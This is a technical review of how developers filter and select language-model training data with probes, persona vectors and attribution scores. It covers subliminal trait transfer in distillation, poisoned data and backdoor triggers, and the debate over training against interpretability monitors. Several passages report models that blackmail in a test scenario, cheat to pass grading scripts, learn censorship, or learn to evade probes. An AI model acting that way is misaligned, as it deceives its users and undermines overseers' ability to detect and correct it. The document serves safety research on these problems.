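A filter based on a concept direction can act only on what the direction captures. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that, for some traits in open language models, the usual procedure does not produce a direction. Borrowing a persona vector from a related fine-tuned model sometimes solved this, but a developer may not have such a model.

A direction can also capture more than the intended trait. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) examined a technique that adds a trait's persona vector to the activations during fine-tuning to keep the model from acquiring that trait. It found signs that persona vectors overlap with the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. The side effects mostly improved safety, but not when the technique targeted sycophancy in a Llama model. Each result came from a single training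 run. A filter that uses the same vector could have similar side effects, for example by removing many examples that teach a model to refuse.

The developer also has to know which trait to look for. Kowal and colleagues tried to avoid this requirement in a toy model with 33 million parameters, which they had trained to produce malicious text whenever a trigger phrase appeared. They compared the model's internal features before and after that training and used the new features as concept directions. Scores based on these directions separated the trigger examples from clean ones with an average precision of up to about 0.95, compared with 0.5 for random scores. The researchers did not need to know the trigger, but they needed a version of the model from before the harmful training.

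### Traits that survive filtering

Developers often train a model on another model's responses, which is called distillation. The student can acquire the teacher's traits along with its skills, and removing the responses that show a trait may not prevent this. In Anthropic's original demonstration of subliminal learning, a teacher that preferred owls generated sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. The preference transferred only when the teacher and student had the same base model.

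More recent experiments have found that traits can pass between different models through ordinary text. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) studied three traits of Gemini models: doubting that the current year is 2026, resorting to blackmail in a contrived test scenario, and expressing negative emotion. The researchers trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the open Olmo project, with answers from the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. The resulting model doubted the date and resorted to blackmail, but it largely did neither when trained on Olmo's original answers to the same prompts. Negative emotion depended little on which model had written the answers.

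They then looked for the prompts responsible for the first two traits. Doubt about the date depended mainly on 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date, and blackmail on 540 where an answer involved role-play. Replacing Gemini's answers to either set of prompts with Olmo's removed the corresponding trait, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect.

*Open distillation of hereditary traits* (Conmy, 2026) repeated the blackmail experiment with publicly available models. The teacher was Gemma 4 31B, which blackmails in nearly every run of the test, and the student was a Nemotron model from Nvidia.

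| Training data for the student | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| No distillation | 4.7% |
| All 20,000 of Gemma's answers | 25.8% |
| The same, with 844 role-play prompts deleted | 26.2% |
| The same, with another model's answers to those 844 prompts | 8.7% |

Matlin and colleagues' distinction between removing and replacing data helps to explain these results. After removal, the remaining answers still come from a model that tends to role-play, and they may be enough to teach the student to do the same. Replacing the answers gives the student direct examples of different behaviour on the prompts that matter most. Google DeepMind's team points out that attribution by removal is ill suited to a trait that any large enough part of the data can produce. Duplicate documents cause the same problem.

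Stricter filtering didn't help much either. In another of Conmy's experiments, a Qwen student learned to express distress from Gemma 3 27B, which tends to do so when users repeatedly tell it that it is wrong. After a judge removed 1,011 of the 20,000 answers for showing any negative emotion, the student trained on the rest had an average distress score of 0.68 out of 10. Removing all 1,988 answers flagged in at least one of several judging passes lowered the score only to 0.63.

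A model can learn censorship from training data that hardly mentions the censored topics. Qwen3.5-9B often denies documented facts about topics that are politically sensitive in China. Training a small Llama model on Qwen's answers raised the share of such facts it denied from 1% to about 35%, even though a classifier had found only four China-related answers among the 20,000 and removed them. Adding 660 questions about China with honest answers from another model lowered the share to about 5%, while adding the same questions with Qwen's answers raised it to 48%.

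The cause is unknown. The remaining data may contain mild versions of the trait, or the student may infer a general character from the teacher's answers and adopt it. Traits don't always transfer; blackmail, for example, did not pass from Gemma to a base Qwen model. *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation* (Koghuashvili, 2026) reports a case that is especially hard to filter. Students trained on a teacher's answers to dilemmas learnt to rationalise breaking a rule, although the dilemmas allowed either choice and so no answer broke one.

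These filters targeted visible content, such as a topic or an emotion, so the experiments don't show whether a concept direction would have done better. It might detect mild versions of a trait that a judge misses. The evidence from subliminal learning is less encouraging. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) explains the transfer as the student gradually moving along a trait direction, even after a cleaning step has removed visible traces of the trait from the data. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) created such data by steering the teacher's activations and found that the data's average gradients correlated with the teacher's hidden preference, but the activations did not. A projection score uses only activations, so it would probably miss this signal, while a gradient-based score such as Concept Influence would be more likely to detect it. Rosser,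 Rajamanoharan and Nanda, in *GhostBusters* (2026), likewise report that their method GradDiff can identify the trait hidden in a poisoned distillation dataset without the trait being specified in advance.

Some harmful effects appear only when examples are combined. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating on programming tasks, all with a system prompt that told the model to care only about passing the grading script. With that prompt, the model gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, about the same as before training. When they mixed in four times as many clean examples that had an ordinary prompt, the rate rose to 16%. They suggest that the clean examples teach the model to associate the bad behaviour with the unusual prompt instead of with the task. A filter that tested the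 cheating examples alone would therefore detect little harm.

Selection can create a trait that was not in the data. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, trained models to continue lists of uniformly random numbers, which no teacher model had generated. They estimated how much each number would push the model towards naming a particular animal as its favourite, and used these estimates to choose which numbers to exclude from the loss. A new model trained on the rest changed its stated favourite to the target animal. The most effective numbers varied between models, and even between training runs that differed only in random seed.

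## Does selecting on an explanation spoil it as an independent check?

If a developer filters training data with a concept direction, that direction may no longer be a reliable way to check whether the finished model still has the trait. Goodhart's law applies to the explanation here, because the developer chose the data to make the direction's readings look good. A good reading may mean that the trait is gone, or only that the direction misses what is left of it.

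In 2026 researchers argued over the broader question of whether anyone should use interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, to train models. Most of the argument was about probes, small classifiers that take a model's activations and estimate whether a trait such as dishonesty is present. The most common kind, a linear probe, uses a single direction in the activations, as a persona vector does.

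### The dispute over interpretability in training

The dispute began in February with *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), an essay by Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools. The essay objects that developers now train a model, evaluate it afterwards and guess what to change, while every dataset teaches things that nobody intended. It proposes "intentional design", which means working out what each example would teach the model and choosing which of those lessons the model learns. For example, if a text solves mathematics problems in the voice of a pirate, ordinary training teaches both the mathematics and the voice. Goodfire would split the gradient into labelled parts and let the model learn only the mathematics. Filtering data with a concept direction is a cruder version of the same idea, since it keeps or drops the whole text.

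Benson (2026), in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, asked whether such training was an instance of "the most forbidden technique". The phrase comes from Zvi Mowshowitz, whose rule is to train only on a model's outputs, and never on how the model produced them or on what an analysis tool finds there. The developer needs that tool to discover misbehaviour, and training on its readings teaches the model to defeat it. Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, quotes this rule alongside Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 warning that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts produces some thoughts that are more aligned and some that are merely harder to detect. One reader of Benson's post added that picking parts of a gradient is safe only if somebody can interpret all the parts correctly, because otherwise the optimisation pressure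 moves into the parts that nobody understands.

Goodfire's essay concedes "a real tension" between training with interpretability and testing with it, and suggests using some techniques for training and others for testing. The two jobs have different requirements anyway, because a tool that runs throughout training has to use little compute, while a thorough test before release can be slow. The essay also notes that this division has a limit, because the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent concepts, and they might all fail on a model that represents concepts differently.

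In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, defended research into training on model internals but not immediate use of the method. Some goals are easier to specify with a model's internals than with its outputs, such as whether it behaved well for the right reasons or only because it could tell that someone was watching. All training also optimises an imperfect proxy for good behaviour, and Nanda sees no reason in principle why outputs should be acceptable proxies and internals forbidden. It is also not settled that interpretability works as a test. Nanda does not yet trust any lie detector for language models, so the check that critics want to protect may not exist.

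The best reply, in a comment on Nanda's post, is that a developer who trains on a model's behaviour can still check the reasoning it writes before answering, and then its activations, but one who trains on the activations has nothing further back to check. If the warning signs then disappear, the model may have improved or just become harder to read, and the developer has no remaining test to tell which. The same commenter expects AI companies to assume that a useful method is harmless until somebody proves otherwise, when the companies should have to show that it is harmless.

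Nanda answered that interpretability includes many techniques, which need not all fail together. Linear probes might fail while non-linear ones still work, or a probe for one concept might fail while probes for others are unaffected. This prediction is plausible, but the commenter is right that somebody should test it before a company relies on it. Nanda shares some of the concern and worries about refitting a probe repeatedly during training, because this could make the model harder for any probe to read, not just one fixed probe. A selection loop like MATES would raise the same worry if its scorer were a probe refitted in every round.

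By July the argument had shifted to when a measure may be used in training. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026) rules out no measure in advance, but requires the developer to hold back other measures that are uncorrelated with the ones used in training. Two measures can be correlated because training makes both less accurate, or because both miss the same misbehaviour from the start. The second matters more for data selection.

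### Three degrees of pressure

Nanda's list of ways to use internals in training includes adding a probe's score to the loss, using it as a reward and altering the activations directly, but not choosing data. Selecting data with a measure may put much less optimisation pressure on it than these methods do, depending on how finely the measure controls the training data. For three cases, the table gives upper limits, in bits, on how much the developer's choice could reveal about the measure. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

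| Use of the measure | Example | What reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among finished datasets | Train a model on each of four datasets and keep the one with the best reading | One of four datasets, a choice worth at most 2 bits |
| Ranking every example | Remove the 30,000 worst-scoring examples out of 378,000 | A choice worth at most about 151,000 bits, with the usual loss on each remaining example |
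| Training against the measure | Add the probe's score to the loss | At every step, the direction in which to change the parameters to lower the score |

The formulas for the gradient show why ranking and direct training differ in kind. Let $S$ be the selected set, $L_i$ the loss on example $i$, $v$ the probe's direction, $a(\theta)$ the activations on some text and $J$ their derivatives with respect to the parameters. A model trained on selected data follows the first gradient below, and a model trained against the probe follows the second:

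$$\sum_{i\in S}\nabla L_i(\theta)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_i\nabla L_i(\theta)+\lambda\,J^\top v$$

The direction $v$ appears only in the second. Suppose the probe reads the first of two activations, and a flattering answer gives (3, 1), for a score of 3. The extra term pushes the first number down. If the later layers can learn to produce flattery from the second number instead, the model might end up at (0, 3), with a score of 0 and as much flattery as before. Training on selected data does not reward this shift. The developer fixed $S$ before training began, so moving the activations neither changes the examples nor lowers the loss on them.

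Reinforcement learning with a probe as the reward falls between these cases. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* explains that the standard methods make high-reward responses more likely without passing a gradient through the probe. But the model keeps producing new responses for the probe to score, so one that happens to evade the probe earns a reward and becomes more common. A single round of data selection lacks this feedback loop because all the scored texts exist before training.

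Byrnes argues that the harm from training with an interpretability tool depends on whether the loop closes, meaning whether the tool's readings change the part of the system that the tool reads. Byrnes thinks that straightforward training of language models on interpretability closes the loop and is almost certainly a bad idea, but that a system with separate parts for beliefs and desires might avoid this. Data selection has no such separation, because the chosen examples update the whole network, including the activations the probe will later read. However, it does not give the network a signal about which changes would fool the probe.

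### Choosing among finished datasets

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (MacDermott, 2025) works through the mildest case, in which a developer uses a test to select among finished models. Suppose 10% of the developer's training methods produce an aligned model, one that pursues what its developers intend, and that 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones pass the test. Out of 100 finished models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones pass, and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones. A developer who discards models until one passes therefore has a 50% chance of getting an aligned one. If the developer instead trains a model to pass, and a misaligned model needs only a tiny change to do so, the chance probably stays near the original 10%.

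The same arithmetic applies if the 100 models differ only in their training data. But it also implies that repeating the test after the developer has chosen adds no information, because the misaligned half of the surviving models have all passed it already. The test would still be as accurate as before on a fresh batch. As with the top-scoring documents, the best result is also partly luck. With four equally good datasets and independent normal errors, it will overstate that dataset's quality by about one standard error on average.

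Real developers use earlier results to decide what to try next, rather than drawing methods at random, as MacDermott acknowledges. After enough rounds, this begins to resemble training on the test. Commenters also noted that the methods may all work or all fail together, in which case discarding failures helps little. In a reply to MacDermott, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues that ordinary training objectives already contain many rough stand-ins for alignment, and that some measures are more useful in training than held out as checks. Even so, choosing among a few finished datasets puts very little optimisation pressure on a measure.

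### Ranking every example

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, used a probe to rank a whole training set. They studied OLMo 2 7B, an open model that learnt during preference training to comply with harmful requests that also specified a format, such as a word limit. The checkpoint from before that training mostly refused them. Xiao and Aranguri generated 150 such requests and computed a direction from the compliant answers and the refusals, as for a persona vector. Each of the 378,000 training examples was a pair of answers, one accepted and one rejected. They scored each pair by the cosine between this direction and the difference in activations between its two answers. Removing the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs and retraining reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%.

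Another language model judged the retrained model's behaviour, so the result does not depend on the probe's readings. Xiao and Aranguri's main results do not cover how well the probe detects harmful answers from the retrained model. In their filtering experiments with Concept Influence, Kowal and colleagues also judged success by the models' answers.

There is good reason to expect such filtering to work mainly by removing the trait. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026) makes this argument about reinforcement learning. If an accurate probe passes 16 of a model's 32 responses, nearly all of the 16 passed because the model behaved well, and very few because the probe failed. Likewise, most texts that survive a filter lack the trait.

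The harmful texts that survive, however, are all ones the probe missed. Suppose a pool contains 1,000 harmful examples, and the developer removes the 900 that the probe detects. A model trained on the rest has far fewer harmful examples to learn from, but any harmful behaviour it does learn comes from the 100 that the probe missed. If its harmful answers resemble those examples, a probe that used to catch 90% of such answers may now catch almost none, even though the model has not hidden anything and the probe has not changed. In that case, the filter has removed most of the harmful data but has also made the probe nearly useless as a check on the model.

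That outcome depends on the model's behaviour resembling the remaining data, which it often does not. The students in Conmy's experiments, for example, still openly expressed some distress after filtering, and a detector used for filtering would probably still detect a trait that is openly expressed. Filtering is also unlikely to spoil a probe if it barely changes the model, though it is then of little use. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026) reports that, for most behaviours, none of the attribution methods, probes or language-model raters tested did better than removing data at random.

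Repeated filtering makes the blind spot worse. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* compares the process to natural selection, in which a tool keeps removing the bad behaviours it catches while further training creates new ones. If a developer filters ten batches of data, each with 90 bad examples that a probe detects and 10 that it misses, the resulting training set contains 100 bad examples, all undetected. A commenter on *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* describes a gentler routine, in which the developer uses the probe only to locate faulty training tasks, repairs them and rewinds the run to before the problem began. Training then doesn't reward the model for evading the probe, although the model might still develop undetected misbehaviour by chance.

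In some experiments on training against monitors, the model learned to evade the monitor. In others, including *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) and Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, the monitor still worked afterwards. Neither result settles what happens when a monitor is used to select training data. If a model learns to evade a probe through the probe's gradient, a model trained on filtered data may not, because it never receives that gradient. A probe that survives direct training may still fail after filtering, because direct training acts on the model's activations as they change, while filtering only selects texts and cannot correct what the model learns from them.

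### Pairs chosen by a probe

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, have come closest to measuring whether selection damages a probe. They had Google's Gemma-3-1B write five responses to each of 10,000 toxic online comments. They then used a linear probe to pick the least and most toxic responses to each comment, and trained the model with DPO to prefer the less toxic one. In other runs, they picked the pairs using the average of ten probes or an ordinary text classifier. The probe's score was not part of the loss, so it affected the model only through the choice of examples.

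The table shows how well probes could recognise the trained model's toxic responses, measured by AUC. This is the probability that a probe gives a random toxic response a higher score than a random non-toxic one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Wehner and Fritz fitted the held-out probes to separate data and did not use them for selection. For the last set, they fitted new probes to the trained model.

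| Pairs chosen by | Toxic responses | AUC, selecting probes | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Before training, 23% of the responses were toxic. The probe used to select the pairs still worked very well on the resulting model, and the held-out probes worked better on that model than on the one trained on pairs selected with the classifier. If the objection were correct, we would expect the opposite. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training a model to prefer one of two responses with different probe scores makes it more likely to keep the features that the probe uses.

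The result is encouraging but fragile, because each row comes from a single training run and the toxicity rates come from 100 prompts. The first and last rows differ by only four responses. In the classifier row, the refitted probes scored 0.770 and the old ones 0.866, which is odd because a probe fitted to the new model should usually perform at least as well on it as an old one. The new model may have produced too few toxic responses to fit a probe properly, in which case the apparent damage from the classifier's choices may be partly noise.

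The experiment also could not have detected a kind of toxicity that both the classifier and the probes miss, because it used the same classifier to choose the pairs in the first row, label the probes' training data and judge whether the final responses were toxic. If the model had moved towards that kind of toxicity, those responses would have been counted as non-toxic in the table.

### The missing experiment

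No published study appears to have measured whether a probe or an attribution method loses accuracy on a model after selecting that model's training documents from a pool. The experiment would be fairly simple to add to work like that of Xiao and Aranguri. The developer would freeze the probe, then train four groups of models from the same checkpoint. The first group would train on the data left by the probe's filter, the second on data with the same number of examples removed at random, and the third on data filtered by an unrelated method that reduces the behaviour by a similar amount. The fourth would train on whichever of several random datasets had the best reading, to cover the mildest kind of selection. Each group would need several random seeds.

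The comparison groups matter because ordinary training can also change how well a probe works. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes fitted to four base models worked almost equally well on models derived from them. On one safety test, the AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.010 after distillation, and by between −0.006 and +0.027 after instruction tuning. In *NeuroFilter* (2026), however, probes at most layers lost accuracy when moved from Qwen 2.5 7B to its instruction-tuned version, although those at several later layers remained accurate. Without a comparison group, a developer might blame selection for a loss that any further training would have caused.

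People who had no part in the selection would label the responses. The probe would then score a set of texts shared by all the models, to test whether activations for the same words have changed, and each model's own responses, to test whether it catches the harm that model produces. Suppose the probe catches 90% of harmful responses from the randomly filtered models but only 60% from the models trained on data it selected. If it catches 90% of the shared harmful texts in both groups, the representation is probably intact, and the selected models' remaining harm is of a kind the probe misses. If it also does worse on the shared texts in the selected models, their activations for the same words have changed. Refitting the probe would then show whether a linear probe can still read the information.

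The developer should report the share of harmful responses caught at the original alarm threshold as well as the AUC. Suppose harmful responses used to score 0.8 and harmless ones 0.3, and after training they score 0.4 and 0.1. The AUC is still perfect, but an alarm set at 0.5 no longer catches any of the harmful responses.

Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% with reasonable confidence takes about 200 harmful responses per group. If filtering has reduced such responses to, say, 5% of the total, the developer would have to generate about 4,000 responses to get that many. That is feasible, since Xiao and Aranguri generated 12,000 from each original checkpoint. But theirs came from only 120 prompts, and responses to the same prompt tend to be similar, so the experiment would need more prompts.

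For an attribution method, the equivalent test is a retraining check. The developer would train one model on data the method selected and another on a random sample of the same size. The method would then predict the effect of removing various groups of examples from each training set, and retraining without those groups would show whether its predictions are less accurate for the selected data. The groups should have a similar range of actual effects in both sets, because selection by itself can lower the correlation between predicted and actual effects.

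## Comparisons with random and cheaper selection

An attribution score can be accurate and still not be worth computing. LESS needs gradients for every candidate example, whereas random selection takes almost no computation and BM25 only compares words. Xia and colleagues gave all three methods the same number of training examples, but did not give random selection or BM25 the extra computation that LESS used for scoring. LESS often lost its advantage in later comparisons, which varied the task, budget, model and data pool. Some of these comparisons also counted the computation used for scoring.

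### Separating the score from the selection rule

A selection method has two parts. The representation turns each example into a list of numbers, so the developer can measure how close a candidate is to the query examples. The selection algorithm then decides which candidates to take. Published methods usually differ in both parts, so comparing two of them doesn't show which part matters. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) varied one part at a time.

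The comparison covered three representations, all with cosine similarity. LESS uses projected gradients. RDS+ averages the last layer's activations (hidden states) over an example's tokens, giving later tokens more weight. It needs only a forward pass through the text, while LESS also needs a backward pass to compute gradients. EMBED uses a small separate model that places texts with similar meanings close together.

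They also compared five selection algorithms. The original LESS algorithm, which they call doubly greedy, ranks each candidate by its highest similarity to any query example. Round-robin goes through the query examples in turn, taking the remaining candidate closest to each, until the budget runs out. The other three use optimal transport, the theory of how to turn one distribution into another with the least total movement. They spread each query example's weight over nearby candidates and keep the candidates that receive the most weight.

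The pool held about 198,000 instructions from the Tulu V2 collection, and the budgets were 500, 1,000, 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 examples. The main model was Llama-2-7B. Each result is an average over three seeds, and the random baseline is an average over three different samples. The researchers also reported the base model's scores without fine-tuning (zero-shot), which earlier papers often left out.

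| Target | Skill | Query examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | Hard reasoning | 81 | 6,511 |
| Codex | Writing short programs | 16 | 148 |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic word problems | 8 | 1,319 |
| TydiQA | Questions in nine languages | 9 | 5,077 |
| MMLU-Pro | Expert knowledge and reasoning | 70 | 12,032 |

To test whether closeness to the query set predicts query loss, they sorted the pool by distance, divided it into ten bands and trained a model on 500 examples from each. With LESS, the loss rose steadily with distance on all five tasks. With RDS+ and EMBED there was little relation, and on some tasks the farthest band gave the lowest loss. The result for LESS held for four newer models and for a second candidate pool. Gradients therefore contain information about the loss that the less compute-intensive representations lack, as they should, since LESS is designed to approximate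 changes in loss.

However, a lower query loss did not always lead to better answers. In the closest band, EMBED had a much higher loss than LESS but better test scores on four of the five tasks. That count may be partly chance, since LESS did best on three tasks when the researchers varied the budget and used several seeds. But when they split the closest band into ten narrower ones, LESS distance still predicted the loss while test scores hardly differed. One likely reason is that the loss depends on the exact wording of the reference answers, while most of these tests check only the final answer or whether a program works. If so, an attribution score could predict the loss correctly without improving performance on the task.

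With round-robin selection, LESS had the lowest query loss on every task. It also had the best test scores on BBH, TydiQA and MMLU-Pro. RDS+ was best on GSM8K, and random samples were competitive on Codex at larger budgets. Selection helped most at small budgets, while at larger ones random samples often matched or beat many of the methods.

The selection algorithm also mattered. Round-robin tended to do best at small budgets and optimal transport at large ones, while the doubly greedy rule did worse than the others on three of the five tasks. Some of LESS's poor results elsewhere may therefore come from its selection rule rather than its gradients. BIDS and CIGA, two modified versions of LESS, also averaged higher than random selection.

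Nayak and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why the advantage shrinks. It compares a random set of $B$ examples with the set of $B$ examples closest to the query set. Under its assumptions, the random set's test loss exceeds the other's by at most

$$C\left[W_{\text{pool}}+W_{\text{best}}+\Delta\left(\frac{c_d}{\sqrt[d]{B}}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2B}}\right)\right]$$

with a probability of at least $1-2\delta$. Here $d$ is the number of dimensions in the representation, $\Delta$ is the largest distance between two candidates, and $C$ and $c_d$ are constants. $W_{\text{pool}}$ and $W_{\text{best}}$ measure how far the pool and the closest set are from the query set.

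The term $c_d/\sqrt[d]{B}$ shrinks very slowly as the budget grows. LESS has 8,192 dimensions, so going from 500 to 10,000 examples lowers the term by less than 0.04%. Nayak and colleagues point out that the data may effectively have far fewer dimensions, and with ten the term would fall by 26%. The pool's distance from the query set doesn't depend on the budget, so the bound never reaches zero. The proof also needs a strongly convex loss, which neural networks don't have. The theorem is compatible with the shrinking gains but doesn't predict their size. A simpler explanation is that the best examples run out, since a budget of 500 takes the closest 0.25% of the pool and one of 10,000 the closest 5%.

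The ranking of methods also changed with the pool. When the researchers repeated the experiments with 200,000 examples from Dolci Instruct, a newer and broader collection, RDS+ and EMBED often matched or beat LESS on BBH, Codex and GSM8K. LESS still did best on TydiQA, and no selection algorithm was consistently ahead. With Tulu V2 and the newer model Qwen3-4B, the zero-shot score on MMLU-Pro was higher than the scores after fine-tuning. Without that baseline, a developer would have seen which selection method scored best on MMLU-Pro, but not that it was better to skip fine-tuning for that task.

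### Selecting from millions of examples

Most studies of instruction selection choose about 10,000 examples from a pool of at most 200,000, while developers often train on hundreds of thousands or millions. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced the selection method RDS+ and tested it on pools of up to 5.8 million examples. They first chose 10,000 examples for each target and trained Llama-2-7B on them. The balanced random baseline draws equally from each source in the pool. Its figures are averages over three runs, while the other figures come from single runs.

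| Target | Balanced random, pool of 200,000 | LESS, pool of 200,000 | RDS+, pool of 200,000 | RDS+, pool of 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 45.4 | 46.7 | 47.0 | 47.5 |
| GSM8K | 16.6 | 21.5 | 20.9 | 33.9 |
| BBH | 40.7 | 41.8 | 42.7 | 42.9 |
| TydiQA | 50.7 | 57.5 | 52.3 | 54.9 |
| Codex | 27.9 | 19.6 | 31.8 | 32.4 |
| SQuAD | 80.6 | 84.7 | 88.2 | 88.5 |
| AlpacaEval (chat) | 33.2 | 37.9 | 42.3 | 53.5 |
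| Average | 42.2 | 44.2 | 46.4 | 50.5 |

LESS beat balanced random selection on six of the seven targets. RDS+ beat LESS by 2.2 points on average, but the gap shrinks to about half a point without Codex, which has only 148 test problems. The two methods therefore roughly tie on the small pool. LESS did especially well on TydiQA, as Nayak and colleagues also found.

The larger pool raised the average score for RDS+ by about four points, mostly through gains on GSM8K and AlpacaEval. Four of the seven methods tested on both pools did worse with the larger one. The researchers did not run LESS on the larger pool, because computing three gradients for each of 5.8 million examples would have exceeded their computing budget. The study therefore doesn't show whether RDS+ outperforms LESS at that scale.

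Ivison and colleagues also used RDS+ to choose a single set of 326,000 examples for all seven targets. The model trained on this set averaged 50.9, about the same as a model trained on the entire pool. Balanced random selection averaged 47.5, and the hand-built Tulu 2 mixture averaged 49.5. With the newer Llama 3.1 8B and a different pool, the advantage of RDS+ over balanced random selection fell from 3.4 points to 1.4.

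Methods based on hidden states are still improving. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) reports a variant that beat RDS+ by about 1.4 points when choosing 70,000 examples from 2 million, and by 1.5 points when choosing 100,000. Both selections also produced slightly better models than training on the full pool.

### Where attribution wins, loses and ties

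*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that covers choosing training data, finding toxic examples and tracing facts to their sources. For pretraining, the table gives average accuracy over seven tests, and for fine-tuning, it gives the test score. For toxic examples, it gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every toxic example ranks above every harmless one. For facts, it gives the share of relevant training examples ranked in the top 50.

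| Task | Random | BM25 | Hidden-state similarity | Gradient similarity | LESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, step 10,000 | 46.7 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 47.6 | – |
| Pretraining, step 30,000 | 49.8 | 50.3 | 50.2 | 50.3 | – |
| Fine-tuning for MMLU | 60.2 | 59.5 | 61.2 | 58.4 | 60.0 |
| Fine-tuning for GSM8K | 59.6 | 60.2 | 59.2 | 57.8 | 59.5 |
| Fine-tuning for BBH | 65.6 | 62.5 | 65.9 | 65.5 | 64.2 |
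| Toxic examples, Llama 3.1 8B | – | – | 0.989 | 0.567 | 0.627 |
| The same, with safe refusals in the pool | – | – | 0.585 | 0.442 | 0.372 |
| Tracing facts, Pythia-1B | – | 0.305 | 0.376 | 0.493 | 0.500 |
| Tracing facts, Llama 3.1 8B | – | 0.313 | 0.625 | 0.626 | 0.491 |

For pretraining, every method beat random selection by about a point or less, and gradient similarity did no better than BM25. The researchers added some randomness to each selection, as MATES does, and the table shows each method's result at the best of four temperatures. With a badly chosen temperature, attribution could do worse than random selection. MATES scored 47.8 at the earlier checkpoint and 50.1 at the later one. A classifier that rates the educational value of web pages scored 47.7 and 50.6 with slightly less computation.

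Jiao and colleagues also selected documents by the measured effect of one training step on each, which is the quantity MATES learns to predict. This scored 50.4 at the later checkpoint, still below the classifier, so a more accurate approximation of one-step influence would not have been enough to beat the classifier. The remaining gap must have another cause, such as the choice of query set or the difference between one training step and many.

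In fine-tuning, LESS scored slightly below the random average on MMLU and GSM8K, where the random runs differed from one another by 1 to 1.5 points. On BBH, it scored 1.4 points below the random average. RDS+ was best on MMLU (62.4) and BBH (66.9), and equalled the random average on GSM8K. The test puts LESS at a slight disadvantage, since the researchers computed gradients at one checkpoint instead of several. But Heo and colleagues also found that LESS did worse than random selection with Llama-3.1-8B, so its early results with Llama-2 may not carry over to newer models.

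To test how well the methods detect toxic examples, the researchers hid fewer than 100 of them among 10,000 ordinary conversations. Hidden-state similarity did almost perfectly with the 8B model, but all the similarity methods did much worse once the researchers added safe refusals of toxic requests, which resemble the toxic examples in style. The score of WildGuard, a language model trained to recognise harmful content, fell only from 0.827 to 0.817.

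Gradients do have a clear advantage in some cases. When Kachler and colleagues searched for toxic examples using one of the three toxic datasets, with refusals in the pool and Pythia-1B as the model, hidden-state similarity scored 0.404 and LESS scored 0.659, though LESS took about 21 times as long. Averaged over all three datasets, the two methods nearly tied for that model, at 0.515 and 0.498 in the results from Jiao and colleagues.

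Attribution does best at tracing facts. The researchers replaced names in the training examples, for instance Microsoft with Google, so that shared words would no longer identify the source. Gradient methods then clearly beat the alternatives for Pythia-1B. With Llama 3.1 8B, gradient similarity only tied with hidden-state similarity and LESS did worse, which doesn't fit the paper's claim of a consistent advantage. Tracing facts is also closer to the original purpose of attribution than choosing new training data is.

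### What scoring costs

Training and computing gradients for scoring both require a forward pass, which takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and a backward pass, which takes about four. The computation needed to score the pool once would therefore be enough to train the same model on the whole pool once, and a comparison is fair only if the baseline also gets that computation.

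Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, write this as a single budget $K$ for both steps:

$$C_{\text{train}}(S)+\sum_{x\in D}C_{\text{score}}(x)\le K$$

Training compute depends only on the selected set $S$, but scoring compute grows with the whole pool $D$. Suppose a developer picks 10,000 examples from a pool of 200,000 and trains on them for two epochs, which takes 20,000 training passes over single examples. If LESS uses three checkpoints, scoring takes the equivalent of another 600,000 passes, so the total is 31 times the compute of training alone. With the same compute, the developer could have trained on the entire pool for three epochs. RDS+ needs one forward pass per candidate, which takes a third of the compute of a training pass, so its total is about 4.3 times the compute of training alone.

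LoRA reduces the compute needed for each gradient by about a third. With LoRA and a single checkpoint, Jiao and colleagues put the total compute for gradient methods at 11 times that of training. In their fine-tuning experiments, scoring took about nine hours and training took an hour and a half on the same kind of processor.

Yin and Rush trained more than 600 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, for MMLU, BBH and IFEval. LESS was consistently the best method when all methods used the same number of training examples, but BM25 and a small embedding model did better for models with 7 and 13 billion parameters when total computation was equal. Scoring with LESS took nearly twice as much computation as one training pass over the whole pool.

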